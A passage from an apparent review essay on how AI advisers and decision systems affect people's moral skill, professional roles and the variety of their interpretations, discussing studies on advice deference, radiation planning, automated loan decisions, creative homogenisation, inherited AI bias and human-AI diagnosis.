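In the first study, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o. Some believed it came from ChatGPT, and others believed it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but believing the advice was his did not significantly change how much it influenced their answers.

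In the second study, 490 people answered a dilemma, then chatted with an adviser that was either helpful or absurd. The absurd adviser told one person with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and keep three varieties of potted plant. Everyone then received sensible-looking advice on the original dilemma and answered it again. Their answers moved by 18.5 points on average, and people who had chatted with the absurd adviser followed the new advice about as much as those who had chatted with the helpful one.

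These results could still mean that people had weighed the reasons, since a reason is equally good whoever offers it. Landes and colleagues therefore varied the reasons in their third study, in which all 663 participants were advised to take the selfish option. One group saw plausible reasons for it, another saw only a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and a third saw nonsense, such as a warning that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated. The restatement moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and the plausible reasons were no more persuasive, while the nonsense moved people about 7 points away from that option.

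Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it. They report that Krügel and colleagues, using a life-and-death dilemma, also found that adding a justification made advice no more persuasive. But the laptop result has another possible explanation. The restatement reminded people that a stranger would pay $100 more, which is the main reason for the selfish choice, so they may have supplied the argument themselves. The participants who rejected the nonsense were also still using some judgment.

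In *What Should (A)I Do?*, a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff (2026) also compared human and AI advisers in four studies and found no meaningful difference in their influence. The content of the advice mattered more. In dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others, advice to respect a moral rule changed people's choices, while advice to bring about the best overall result had little effect. In the last study, people decided first and then heard from an adviser who disagreed. Many changed their decision, and they did so more often when they found the advice helpful.

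Both works measure deference or advice-following, and neither tests what people can do after the adviser is gone. If following advice weakens moral skill, a trusted friend or a priest could weaken it too. A machine might differ because people can consult it far more often.

The people in the laptop study changed their answers without any new evidence. This also complicates the idea of revisability, because a group whose members drop an interpretation as soon as a system suggests another would look open-minded even if they had no new evidence for the change.

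*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which 53 participants rated moral scenarios, then discussed four with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgment and four with a neutral one. The first chatbot moved their ratings in the intended direction, either stricter or more lenient, and the shift was larger two weeks later. The neutral chatbot had no effect. So talking to a chatbot about morality can have a lasting effect on people's judgments, at least in a small sample. But people can change their moral judgments without losing moral skill. To show a loss of skill, the researchers would have had to find that participants noticed less or reasoned worse about scenarios they had never discussed.

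### When nobody meets the problem without the tool

An officer who has lost some moral skill may have a colleague who hasn't. The care home will probably get its crew if one person points out that the residents can't walk. Moral de-skilling becomes collective when everyone sees a problem only through the same tool, so nobody notices what the tool omits.

*From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs, 2024) discusses software that plans delivery rounds. Someone planning by hand can compare only a few routes, so her rounds usually contain some slack, and the drivers can adapt them a little. Software that minimises distance or time finds much tighter rounds, but it removes minutes that count as unproductive and that people use to recover or consult one another. Designers seldom include even the place where a driver would like to stop for lunch.

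Suppose the old slack included twenty minutes at a depot where the lorry drivers had coffee together. The new rounds stagger their arrivals, so each driver now spends the whole day alone. The software doesn't account for isolation, so no figure on the planner's screen gets worse. A planner who used to build rounds by hand may restore the coffee stop because she remembers the drivers grumbling when she once broke it up. Her successor has only compared rounds by kilometres and hours. Once every haulage firm uses similar software, he can't learn from a competitor with different rounds, and loneliness comes to seem like part of driving a lorry.

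The designers are badly placed to prevent this. According to Bellenguez and colleagues, designers have to work with general rules set long before anyone drives a round. The planner knows the exceptions from trying things out and hearing what went wrong, but she can't pass all of that on in advance. Each side may also leave a difficult question to the other. The designers might expect the firm to mention isolation if it matters, while the firm might expect good software to cover whatever matters.

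The drivers do notice that they eat alone. But there is no longer anyone who can change the rounds and who understands that the drivers' complaint is about the rounds. A firm where drivers and planners talk every week might therefore avoid the problem, even if no planner has ever drawn a route by hand. To find out whether the loss is real, a researcher could show the same rounds to planners who learned by hand and to planners who have only used software, and ask both groups what is wrong with the rounds.

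A tool can also include every consideration but make one far more prominent. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2021) investigated whether risk scores change how people weigh risk against other values. Imagine a judge who sees a score for the chance that a defendant will reoffend, while the defendant's job and children appear only in the file. She might give risk more weight while she can see the score, then return to her old balance without it. The score would have distorted her judgment, but she would have lost no skill. It would be moral de-skilling if she no longer thought to ask about the children when she worked without scores again.

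Some moral habits, such as reciprocity, exist only between people. Hirokazu Shirado, Shunichi Kasahara and Nicholas Christakis (2023) studied reciprocity between drivers who had automated assistance. When two cars meet on a narrow road, one driver gives way and can expect others to do the same for her another day. If the cars manage the encounter themselves, neither driver has a favour to give or return. Switching the assistance off would show whether the drivers have lost the habit. It could be harder to regain than a private skill, because a driver who gives way and never gets anything back will probably stop.

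A group can become less scrupulous without any of its members changing. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models people who choose AI agents to act for them in dealings with others. Each person's moral preferences stay fixed within a dealing, but the agents change which preferences are advantageous, so the mix of people shifts over time. In the haulage firms, the planners who cared most about the drivers might have found the new job dull and left. Someone who compared the profession before and after would then see a moral decline, but would be wrong to blame it on lost practice.

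### Three replies

Some philosophers want machines that ask questions and leave the answers to people. Landes and colleagues cite proposals by Lara and Deckers and by Volkman and Gabriels for an artificial adviser that holds a Socratic dialogue, questioning people about their beliefs as Socrates did. In the control room, such an adviser might ask, "Who would be worst off if the crew came an hour late?" The officers would still have to notice what matters, weigh it and decide, so they would keep practising those skills.

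This answers Vallor's argument because people still have occasion to practise moral judgement. It also avoids the problem in the laptop study, since people can't adopt a recommendation the machine never makes. But answering questions takes effort, and people at the end of a night shift may just want an answer, as some participants did in the fraction experiments. Questions can also steer people. An adviser that always asked about lateness and never about fairness would narrow what the officers considered, and they might still feel they had worked everything out for themselves.

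Others argue that automation frees people's judgment for harder cases. In a domestic example from the Australian National University plan, robots take over shopping and cooking, and parents become more involved with their children. At work, the system would handle the routine calls, leaving the officers time to think properly about the care home.

But people may need the routine cases to learn on because, according to the same plan, expertise with unusual cases grows out of dealing with simple ones. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds that people may always delegate the same task first, because that frees the most judgment for everything else. They would then lose one narrow skill completely while using the others more than ever. The paper offers no sure remedy, but it suggests that people who reflect on their own character may notice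 the decline.

People also might not spend the saved time on the hard cases. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, doubt the similar promise that AI will give doctors more time with their patients. They argue that hospitals may use the saved time to treat more patients, because patient numbers are much easier to measure than care. Individuals may not keep the hard cases either. In the second donation experiment, 17% of the people who found the decision very easy handed it over, compared with 41% of those who found it very difficult. Participants rated the difficulty themselves, so this is only a correlation, but the reply depends on the opposite being true. Vallor's later *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* argues more broadly that automation has historically tended to create new fields for human expertise, but that current economic and political conditions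 may break that pattern.

The most direct challenge to Vallor is that a reliable system should make some moral decisions even if people lose skill. Landes and colleagues cite philosophers who would hand moral decisions to a morally superior machine. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Vallor discusses, argues that robots could use force more precisely than frightened and angry soldiers. If fewer civilians die as a result, it seems odd to regret that the soldiers got less practice in moral judgment.

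Vallor accepts that lives saved have to count. But she thinks moral skill has value in itself, as a craftsman's skill does, and that its loss would be regrettable even if machines produced equally good results. People who care mainly about results won't find that persuasive, but they could more easily accept her practical proposal, which is to automate the decisions that people consistently get badly wrong and leave soldiers plenty of others to practise on. An emergency service could follow the same rule if its records showed, say, that tired officers regularly forgot callers who had rung only once.

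Another argument for keeping moral skill appeals only to results. The Australian National University plan notes that AI systems learn from past data and reproduce past values, while moral standards change. People therefore need enough moral skill to notice when a system's values are out of date. They also need it to decide whether the system is reliable, because no laboratory test can show whether the family should have come before the care home. Someone has to judge whether 81 points against 78 was a fair result, and she can't learn how to do that from the scores.

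## How does working with a system change people's sense of their role?

Before an officer can judge whether 81 points against 78 was fair, she has to think that judging it is her job. In *Sensemaking in Organizations* (1995), Weick listed seven properties of sensemaking and put identity construction first. The order makes sense because the other properties depend on identity construction. For example, Weick holds that people build their account of an event from a few cues, and which cues they pick depends on what they think they are there to do.

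Suppose software on a hospital ward raises an alert because a patient's heart rate has risen and his blood pressure has dropped. A nurse who sees herself as the person looking after him takes the alert as a reason to examine him. She finds him confused and sweating, and considers infection, internal bleeding or the wrong drug. Another nurse, who sees her role as monitoring the software's outputs, treats the alert as a flag to clear. She checks that the sensor is attached, sees that colleagues cleared two similar flags that shift, and clears this one. She may be just as good at diagnosis as the first nurse, but she doesn't think it is part of her role.

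The nurses' roles also affect what evidence they get. Weick (1988), in *Enacted sensemaking in crisis situations*, argued that people concentrate on circumstances they feel able to deal with and ignore others. In one of his examples, a console operator in a chemical plant faces a puzzling mixture of dials, lights and sounds and finds out what the problem is only by acting on it. A nurse who clears the flag instead of going to the bed doesn't learn that the patient is confused, so she has no reason to think she was wrong.

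### How a role might shrink

Comes argues that full automation would remove this identity-forming process. In a partly automated workplace, the change could happen in four steps:

1. Tasks change. The hospital moves the nurse from the ward to a room where she watches alerts for sixty patients.
2. The role shrinks to checking. She spends her shifts accepting or dismissing flags, and comes to think of herself as someone who handles alerts.
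3. Other people respond to the new role. Her manager praises her for clearing the queue quickly, and the doctors stop asking her how a patient seems.
4. She stops raising interpretations. One night she suspects that four patients on different wards have all had fluid from a contaminated batch, but she assumes that somebody on the wards will say so if it matters.

The third step makes this more than a change of duties. Vough, Caza and Maitlis (2020), in *Making Sense of Myself*, review research on identity and sensemaking and describe the two as a loop. Who people think they are influences how they interpret an event, and that interpretation, together with other people's responses, can change who they think they are. For example, a nurse whom everyone treats as a checker would find it hard to keep seeing herself as anything else.

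### A year with cancer specialists

Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed a system through its first twelve months of routine use in a North American hospital group with five sites. The system, which they call RadPlan, drafts radiation plans for cancer patients, and staff review and adjust the drafts. A plan has to deliver enough radiation to the tumour while sparing healthy tissue. Several quite different plans may be valid for the same patient, so the work is closer to interpretation than looking for polyps is.

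The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, who direct the treatment, 12 physicists, who fine-tune the machines, seven dosimetrists, who design the plans, and eight administrators. Ehsan and colleagues held 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud while working, 24 interviews, and five workshops in which participants drew comic strips about their relationship with the system. The researchers transcribed 63 hours of material and grouped what people said into themes, which they developed as they went along.

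RadPlan was a success by the hospital's own measures, with planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better, but after a few months some of the staff became uneasy. One senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." He used to sense at once when something was off in a complex plan, but now did so less often. Ehsan and colleagues call this gradual dulling of expert judgment "intuition rust". A dosimetrist who normally made three or four candidate plans by hand often stopped at one or two after seeing RadPlan's.

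By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. In a workshop, a couple of them made a plan without the system and took longer than they used to, though this was only an informal exercise.

People also began to talk about their jobs differently. Early on, they described RadPlan as a "teammate" or an "assistant". Later, some feared becoming "AI babysitters" or "button-pushers". Ehsan and colleagues call this "identity commoditization", the fear or reality that a specialist's role is turning into a generic job that anyone could do. Participants feared losing their posts less than keeping them with little left to do that needed their expertise. A few thought managers might come to see clinicians as expensive supervisors for the AI. Ehsan and colleagues saw no manager act on such a view during the study, although one participant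 recalled administrators asking whether each shift needed two physicists.

Some people resisted these changes. A senior oncologist ignored RadPlan's draft for a palliative patient with unusual anatomy, because the system couldn't take the patient's circumstances into account. Another participant made one plan a week without RadPlan. A physicist started a weekly bet in which the team predicted what RadPlan would produce before running it, and whoever came closest won a coffee.

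A qualitative study like this is good for finding changes that the hospital's figures wouldn't show, such as the oncologist's unease and the plans that the dosimetrist no longer made. It also records how people explain a change to themselves, which matters when the subject is their sense of their role. But it can't show how common these experiences are or whether RadPlan caused them, because the participants were volunteers, and Ehsan and colleagues had no comparison hospital without the system.

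The order of events is also less certain than it looks. Ehsan and colleagues describe three stages: hidden effects, then loss of skill, then doubts about identity. But the 24 interviews seem to have been with 24 different people, so comparing early and late interviews mostly means comparing different people, although the workshops did bring some of the same people back. The published comic strip that shows the whole progression combines frames by different participants. Some quotations also carry participant numbers missing from the participant list, so it isn't always clear whose experience they describe.

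### The framework they built

Ehsan and colleagues responded to the staff's concerns by changing the system they were studying. They added a display to RadPlan that showed who had changed a plan, what they had changed, when and why. Participants said that watching colleagues override the system helped them to question it. One oncologist said that in one month his team had caught 23 breaches of dose limits that the AI had missed.

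Together with the staff, they then developed a framework for what they call "sociotechnical immunity", the capacity to sense, contain and recover from hidden harm. They tried it on two scenarios, one about RadPlan and one about a programming assistant:

| Step | In the hospital | In a software team |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Someone approves a borderline plan with one click | AI-written code goes in with no human edits |
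| Contain | A colleague reviews the plan without AI | Two engineers review the code without AI |
| Recover | Staff record the override and its reasons, and make plans by hand every month | Engineers log the override and write some code by hand every month |

The framework also includes questions for three groups. Workers ask which tasks give their job meaning, which skills are fading, and how they would notice that they trust the system too much. Designers ask how to show the system's uncertainty and which tasks people would be glad to lose. Managers ask what they should never automate, what to do with the time saved, and how staff can override the system without being penalised.

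Seven hospital staff and ten software workers evaluated the framework in two workshops. They liked having shared words for something they had felt but struggled to explain to management. But they worked through scenarios and imagined the results, so the workshops show that staff find the framework usable, not that it preserves skills or roles. Several participants doubted that the new habits would last unless they became part of existing routines.

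The records may also create a conflict of interest. Ehsan and colleagues intend them to serve as quality control and as proof that the hospital needs its specialists. One dosimetrist said that each time she documented why she had rejected a suggestion, she was building "a case file for my own necessity". This gives people a reason to keep questioning the system, but possibly also to reject good plans.

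### Loan consultants who no longer decide

The cancer specialists could still overrule RadPlan. Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, studied bank employees who had lost that power. Since 2017, a system they call CleverLoan had made all decisions on private loans of up to $100,000 at a large banking group. Consultants entered the customer's details, waited a few minutes and passed on the answer. They couldn't change the answer and didn't know how the system had reached it. In 2019, Strich and colleagues interviewed 39 consultants, 14 of the bank's managers and 11 people at the system's supplier.

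Consultants who used to make loan decisions themselves remembered being "creative artists" and "problem solvers". One compared the old job to being a mayor or a pastor, someone people could always go to for advice. Now the consultants felt like data entry assistants. A manager at the bank said the consultant's opinion of a decision "doesn't really matter".

Other consultants had come from the front desk or were new to the bank, and could do the job only because CleverLoan had taken over its hardest part. They had the same duties as the experienced consultants, but felt that the system had promoted them. One was pleased that he no longer had to argue with customers about a rejection, since the decision was final. Another thought that because the system decided, "you can't actually make mistakes".

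Strich and colleagues identify seven ways in which the two groups protected or strengthened their sense of their role. The experienced consultants used four:

- They approached customers before money ran short, using CleverLoan's warnings about missed payments or applications to other banks.
- They turned the conversation towards savings plans, insurance and other products that the system affected less.
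- They stressed that they could handle complicated questions, or a system failure, better than the newcomers could.
- Some entered false data. CleverLoan rejected people who had only recently moved to Germany, so a consultant who thought a customer deserved a loan might change one year of residence to two.

The newcomers referred disappointed customers to the system, followed its illustrated guidelines when explaining a decision, and asked the supplier questions by live chat. One liked the chat because she could ask questions without her colleagues finding out what she didn't know.

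These are people's accounts of their own work, and they describe the old job from memory. Status may also explain the contrast between the groups better than AI does, since the experienced consultants had lost status and the newcomers had gained it. The loss of the consultants' judgement was also not clearly bad for the bank. Managers had blamed high default rates on inconsistent, subjective decisions, and after CleverLoan was introduced, defaults fell and profits rose.

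### People who redefined their role

A system that takes over a central task doesn't always shrink the role. Strich and colleagues cite Nelson and Irwin's 2014 study of librarians and internet search. At first, the librarians disparaged search engines and set themselves apart from them. Over time, the librarians started using search engines and rebuilt their professional identity around helping people search. Strich and colleagues think the loan consultants couldn't have done the same, because they had no way to influence CleverLoan or get better at using it.

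Generative AI usually leaves its users more discretion than CleverLoan did. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), some practitioners wondered whether their work was still authentic now that AI performed its core activities. But a test engineer said the purpose of AI should be to produce better tests, not to make her faster. She thought a human checkpoint becomes more important as developers delegate more. Checking was already part of her profession, so for her the change enlarged the role, whereas a dosimetrist who ends up checking has lost the part of the job she trained for.

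Experience, as well as occupation, seems to affect how people see their role. *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals* (2026) discusses a study of 11 software engineers at one company, in which seniority influenced how people adapted their professional identity. People may also change their view of their role more than once. *Where Does the Human End?* (2026), which covers five years of Chinese digital painting, describes artists repeatedly reconsidering which parts of a picture they do themselves and which parts they can claim as their own. An interview after six months could therefore take place while someone is still adjusting.

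### Does a changed role narrow what a group considers?

Most of this research is about how people feel about their work. The fourth step in the nurse's story matters most for the narrowing hypothesis, and it combines two claims. People in a checking role might think of fewer explanations, or they might think of just as many but not share them. Either way, the group hears fewer explanations.

Some evidence suggests that roles limit interpretation. Vough and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Murphy in which flight attendants saw their role as serving passengers and keeping them calm. In an emergency, they had difficulty taking charge, or even seeing that they could. Vough and colleagues also cite an experiment by Leavitt and colleagues (2012), in which people with two occupations made different moral judgments depending on which occupation they had in mind. This is better evidence of cause and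 effect, because the same person can occupy either role. But it shows that judgments change with the role, not that their range narrows, and neither study involved AI.

Judging by the bank, unhappiness is a poor guide to whether people have stopped interpreting. The consultants who resented CleverLoan still formed their own view of each customer, and some held it strongly enough to falsify an application. The contented newcomers left the judgement to the system, so a staff satisfaction survey would have raised concern about the wrong group. Vough and colleagues also report that a threat to people's identity often prompts them to try to make sense of their situation, so a group may discuss more interpretations while its members are still upset about the change. That discussion might stop only when new staff arrive who have never known the job any other way.

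However, the bank case doesn't establish that consultants stopped speaking up because their sense of their role had changed. They had also lost the authority to decide, so arguing for a customer was pointless however they saw their job. The falsified applications also show that people can keep interpreting cases for themselves without the group learning from it. A consultant who changes one year to two has acted on her own reading of the customer, but her colleagues never hear it and can't see it in the bank's records.

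The dosimetrist's plans are the closest these studies come to a count of alternatives. She went from making three or four plans to making one or two, and her explanation was that RadPlan was fast and its plans were decent. She didn't say that exploring alternatives had stopped being her job. Convenience could therefore reduce the number of options people consider without changing how they see themselves, and the doubts about identity could be a separate effect of the same system.

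For a group, it may matter more whether everyone ends up in the same role. An oncologist, a physicist and a dosimetrist notice different things about a treatment plan partly because they have different jobs. If all three become checkers of one draft, the team could lose that variety even if each is as thoughtful as before. But a software team that gains a tester whose job is to doubt the output might consider more possibilities than it used to.

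Vough and colleagues point out that most research on identity and sensemaking relies on interviews, and they call for experiments that vary which identity people have in mind. A hospital could run one with nurses. All of them would see the same ambiguous alerts and patient notes and have the same power to act, but half would be responsible for the patients and half for checking the software. Each nurse would write down every cause she could think of before discussing the case in a group. If the checkers wrote down fewer causes than the other nurses, the role would have narrowed their thinking. If they wrote down just as many but mentioned fewer in the discussion, they would have thought of causes they didn't raise, and the ward sister might recover these by asking each nurse in turn.

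## Do people who use the same system come to interpret things alike?

A measure of variety works better if it accounts for how many people hold each interpretation. If the ward sister only counted the different causes on the nurses' lists, a cause that nine nurses favour would count the same as one that a single nurse favours, so the total might hardly change while nearly everybody moved to one explanation.

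### Counting interpretations

The effective number of interpretations is

1/Σp²,

where p is the share of the group that holds a particular interpretation, and Σ means adding up the squares of all the shares. Suppose ten analysts read the raw messages from the storm. Four blame the river, three the drains, two a pumping station and one a burst main. The squares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30, so the group has 1/0.30 = 3.3 effective interpretations. If the analysts had all read one summary headed "river flood" instead, perhaps eight would have blamed the river, one the drains and one the main. The squares would then add up to 0.66, giving an effective number of 1.5. A plain count would only have dropped from four to three.

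The sum of squares is the chance that two analysts picked at random agree, if the same analyst can be picked twice. It is 30% in the first case and 66% in the second. Ecologists use the same formula to count species, and political scientists use it to count parties in a parliament.

The number does not measure revisability or show whether anyone is right, and it depends on how the researcher sorts the answers. Counting the drains and the pumping station as a single interpretation would lower the first group's number from 3.3 to 2.4.

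Most experiments on convergence measure the similarity of texts rather than of interpretations. Software turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates the cosine of the angle between two lists. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. "The river has flooded Mill Street" and "A burst main has flooded Mill Street" would probably score as very similar, although a crew would have to go to a different place for each. Rising similarity is therefore only indirect evidence that people hold fewer interpretations.

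### Better stories that resemble each other

In the best-known early study, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked people to write eight-sentence stories and let some of them see up to five story ideas from a language model. Readers found the stories written with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writers were less creative. But those stories were also more similar to each other than the stories people wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer benefits from the AI ideas while the stories as a group become less varied.

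*The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that Doshi, Hauser and their co-authors later found the same pattern in humorous caption contests and collaborative storytelling. PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* describes a study by Alwin de Rooij and Michael Mose Biskjaer with similar findings.

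The effect may depend on the model. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) objects that earlier work on the sameness of AI output tested only particular models at one point in time, and that more capable models could give answers better fitted to each request. If they do, the early experiments overstate how alike people become when they use current systems. But people may also adopt more of the output as it improves, which would make them more alike.

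### Students who lost ChatGPT

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, tested 61 students to see whether convergence persists after people stop using the system. (This is not the Liu of the fraction experiments.) On each of seven days, the students had three minutes to list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a brick, and they also proposed new features for a product, such as virtual-reality glasses. A random half had ChatGPT on days two to six. Everyone worked without it on the first and last days, and again a month later, when they listed uses for a sponge.

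Students' ideas were more novel and more useful with ChatGPT, but most of this advantage disappeared when they lost access to it. The table shows the cosine similarity of the students' ideas for using the objects. The figures for days two to six are averages of the published daily values.

| | Never had ChatGPT | Had ChatGPT on days 2–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2–6 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
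| Day 7 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| A month later | 0.33 | 0.39 |

After a month, the former ChatGPT users' ideas were still significantly more alike than the other group's (p ≤ 0.001). The gap was a little under half as large as when they were using the system.

However, the gap was twice as large after a month as on day seven, whereas a habit would be expected to be strongest the day after people lose the system and then fade. A second measure, which maps the ideas by meaning and calculates the area they cover, was 0.22 for both groups on day seven, then 0.15 for the former users and 0.23 for the others a month later. Some students may have kept using ChatGPT in the meantime, in which case its influence would have continued.

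The last test also used only one object. If Liu and colleagues treated each pair of ideas as a separate observation, their p-value is too low, because one student with unusual ideas affects every comparison that involves her. The reported return to normal creativity isn't entirely clear either, since one of their tables shows the former users still had an advantage in novelty after a month (p = 0.038).

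Still, this is the longest follow-up among these experiments, and it gives some reason to think that people can stay more alike after a system is gone, which is the second of the three tests for path dependence. But the students had all used the same assistant, so they may just have remembered a shared default.

### Inheriting a system's mistakes

Unlike finding uses for a sponge, the task in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) had correct answers, so the study could test whether people adopted an AI's errors. Participants looked at pictures of invented tissue samples made up of dark and light cells, and decided from the majority colour whether the patient had a fictitious disease. Some participants also saw labels from a simulated AI, which was always wrong about samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, and right about the rest.

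In one experiment, 199 people classified 60 samples, and about half of the people saw an AI's labels. Everyone then classified another 25 samples without labels. In the first round, people who saw the labels misclassified 35% of the 40/60 samples, compared with 6% for people working alone. In the second, they still misclassified 18%, compared with 5%.

In the next experiment, 197 people did the task both with and without the AI, in different orders. When those who started with the AI lost it, their error rate on the 40/60 samples fell only from 37% to 33%. Those who started alone had an error rate of only 7%. Vicente and Matute expected this experience to protect them, but their error rate also rose to 37% when the AI was introduced. About 81% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, so many must have followed it despite knowing it was fallible.

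Both experiments included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. These had no correct answer, and the AI had never labelled any like them. People who had already worked with the AI more often classified them the way it had classified the 40/60 samples. The differences were 0.37 and 0.61 standard deviations, which are small to medium effects. Vicente and Matute consider whether the remaining errors arose because people had learned the AI's rule or because they were slow to start looking carefully again. The results for the ambiguous samples favour the first explanation, because someone who was only inattentive would have had no reason to favour the AI's classification.

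However, the unaided phase came right after the aided one, so these results cover only a period of minutes. Vicente and Matute mention influence "in the long term", but they didn't test it.

People can also adopt a system's bias without their answers becoming less varied. In the first of these two experiments, 95% of the unassisted group's answers on the 40/60 samples in the last phase were correct, which gives an effective number of 1.1. Among people who had used the AI, the split was 82% to 18%, which gives 1.4. Their answers were more varied because some people still followed the biased system while others followed the picture. On the ambiguous samples in the second experiment, the effective number fell from 2.0 to 1.6. Much of the evidence that reaches a control room at night is also ambiguous, and a system may make a group's interpretations more alike in such cases, even if it makes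 them more varied when the evidence is clear.

### When the system has learned from people

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied an AI that learned its bias from people, whereas Vicente and Matute built the bias into theirs. They showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. They then trained a neural network on these answers, and it answered "sad" 65% of the time.

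The network amplified the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When answers are hard to predict from the faces, a program can improve its score by guessing the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the network on random answers, 53% of which were "sad". It then answered "sad" every time. When they trained it on accurate answers with the same slight bias, it did not amplify the bias.

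Another 50 people then judged 300 arrays with the network's help. Each time they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change theirs. Glickman and Sharot focused mainly on the first answers, which people gave before seeing the network's answer for that array. The share of "sad" among these rose from 49.9% before people started using the network to 56.3% while they used it, and reached 61.4% in the last block. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change.

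People were also influenced less when they thought the network was another person. They changed their answer in 17% of disagreements, compared with 33% otherwise, and their own first answers drifted less.

Glickman and Sharot describe this as a feedback loop in which small errors grow into larger ones. It resembles the patrol records in predictive policing, except that here the bias passes through people's own judgement. But they followed the loop only once and didn't train a second network on the second group's answers, so we don't know whether the bias would have kept growing. People who worked alone also corrected themselves. In the first group, the share of "sad" answers fell from 57% in the first block to 52% after that.

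In a further experiment with 100 participants, people saw photographs of a man and a woman from each of three groups, White, Asian and Black, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at portraits of financial managers by Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, 85% of which showed White men. Afterwards they chose the White man 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. Calculated from the published shares for all six photographs, the effective number of choices fell from 4.8 to 4.3. In a comparison group that looked at abstract patterns, it went from 5.2 to 5.3. The loss of variety is real but small, and Glickman and Sharot say they don't know how long such effects last.

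### Writing with a slanted assistant

People can also adopt a view by writing it down. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that tended to suggest arguments in favour, and others had one that tended to suggest arguments against. Independent judges found that the assistant affected the opinions in the posts, and a survey afterwards showed that the writers' own opinions had shifted too. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), most participants didn't notice that the assistant was biased.

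In two experiments with 2,582 people, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, found that biased autocomplete suggestions again moved writers' attitudes towards the assistant's position (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2026). The suggestions had more influence than arguments that people only read, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. One explanation is that people come to believe things partly because they have written them.

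Whether such assistants make people's views more alike depends on who uses which one. If everybody uses the same assistant, it shifts their views in the same direction. But Jakesch and colleagues' two assistants moved their users' views further apart, so a town split evenly between them would probably end up more divided than before.

Williams-Ceci and her colleagues warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in their opinions. In Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, she says this surprised the team, because similar warnings can protect people from misinformation.

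Yet warnings did have some effect on how people classified the tissue samples. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, told some of 175 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave the rest no figure. With the AI, the first group misclassified 13% of the samples the AI was biased about, the second 20% and the third 29%. Without the AI, the figures were 7%, 13% and 19%, but these differences were not statistically significant.

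A second experiment, with 198 people, used a general notice that AI can be biased and make mistakes. With the AI, people who read the notice had an error rate of about 17%, compared with 30% for those who didn't. Afterwards, the rates were about 14% and 28%. In a third experiment, people who had read the notice still did worse than people who had never had the AI.

The difference between the two sets of results may depend on whether people can check the AI's output against evidence. Someone who distrusts a label can look at the cells again, but someone who distrusts a suggested sentence about social media can only compare it with her own opinion, which the assistant is changing. Consistent with this explanation, warnings made no significant difference to how people classified the ambiguous samples in either of Vicente and Matute's first two experiments. If the same holds in a control room,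 an on-screen warning would help officers when the river gauge plainly contradicts the summary, but not when the messages could mean several things.

### Errors that differ

A system can also add an interpretation that nobody in the group had thought of. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Doctors had submitted 40,762 answers, many of which were ranked lists of diagnoses. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then merged the lists. A diagnosis earned more points for ranking high on a list and for coming from a more accurate source.

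Mixed groups of doctors and models did best. Adding the best model to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor. The five models together beat 85% of the doctors, but adding a single doctor could still improve on one model's results.

This works because doctors and models make different mistakes. When a model missed the correct diagnosis altogether, an individual doctor listed it in 30 to 38% of cases, depending on the model. Models agreed with each other more than with doctors, especially when the models were wrong.

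For example, suppose two of five doctors name the correct diagnosis and the other three each name a different wrong one. The correct diagnosis wins with two votes, and the effective number of interpretations is 3.6. If those three had all adopted the same wrong diagnosis from a model, it would have won by three votes to two, and the effective number would have been 1.9. The group would have gotten the case wrong, even though the individual doctors were no less accurate.

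In Zöller and colleagues' study, the doctors and models never saw each other's answers, and the researchers combined them afterwards. This gave the doctors no chance to drift towards the models, so the study doesn't contradict the experiments in which people drifted towards a system. It shows how much a system can contribute when people have already committed to a view. The models are old, and newer ones may have fewer or different gaps for a doctor to fill.

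### Agreement that is correct

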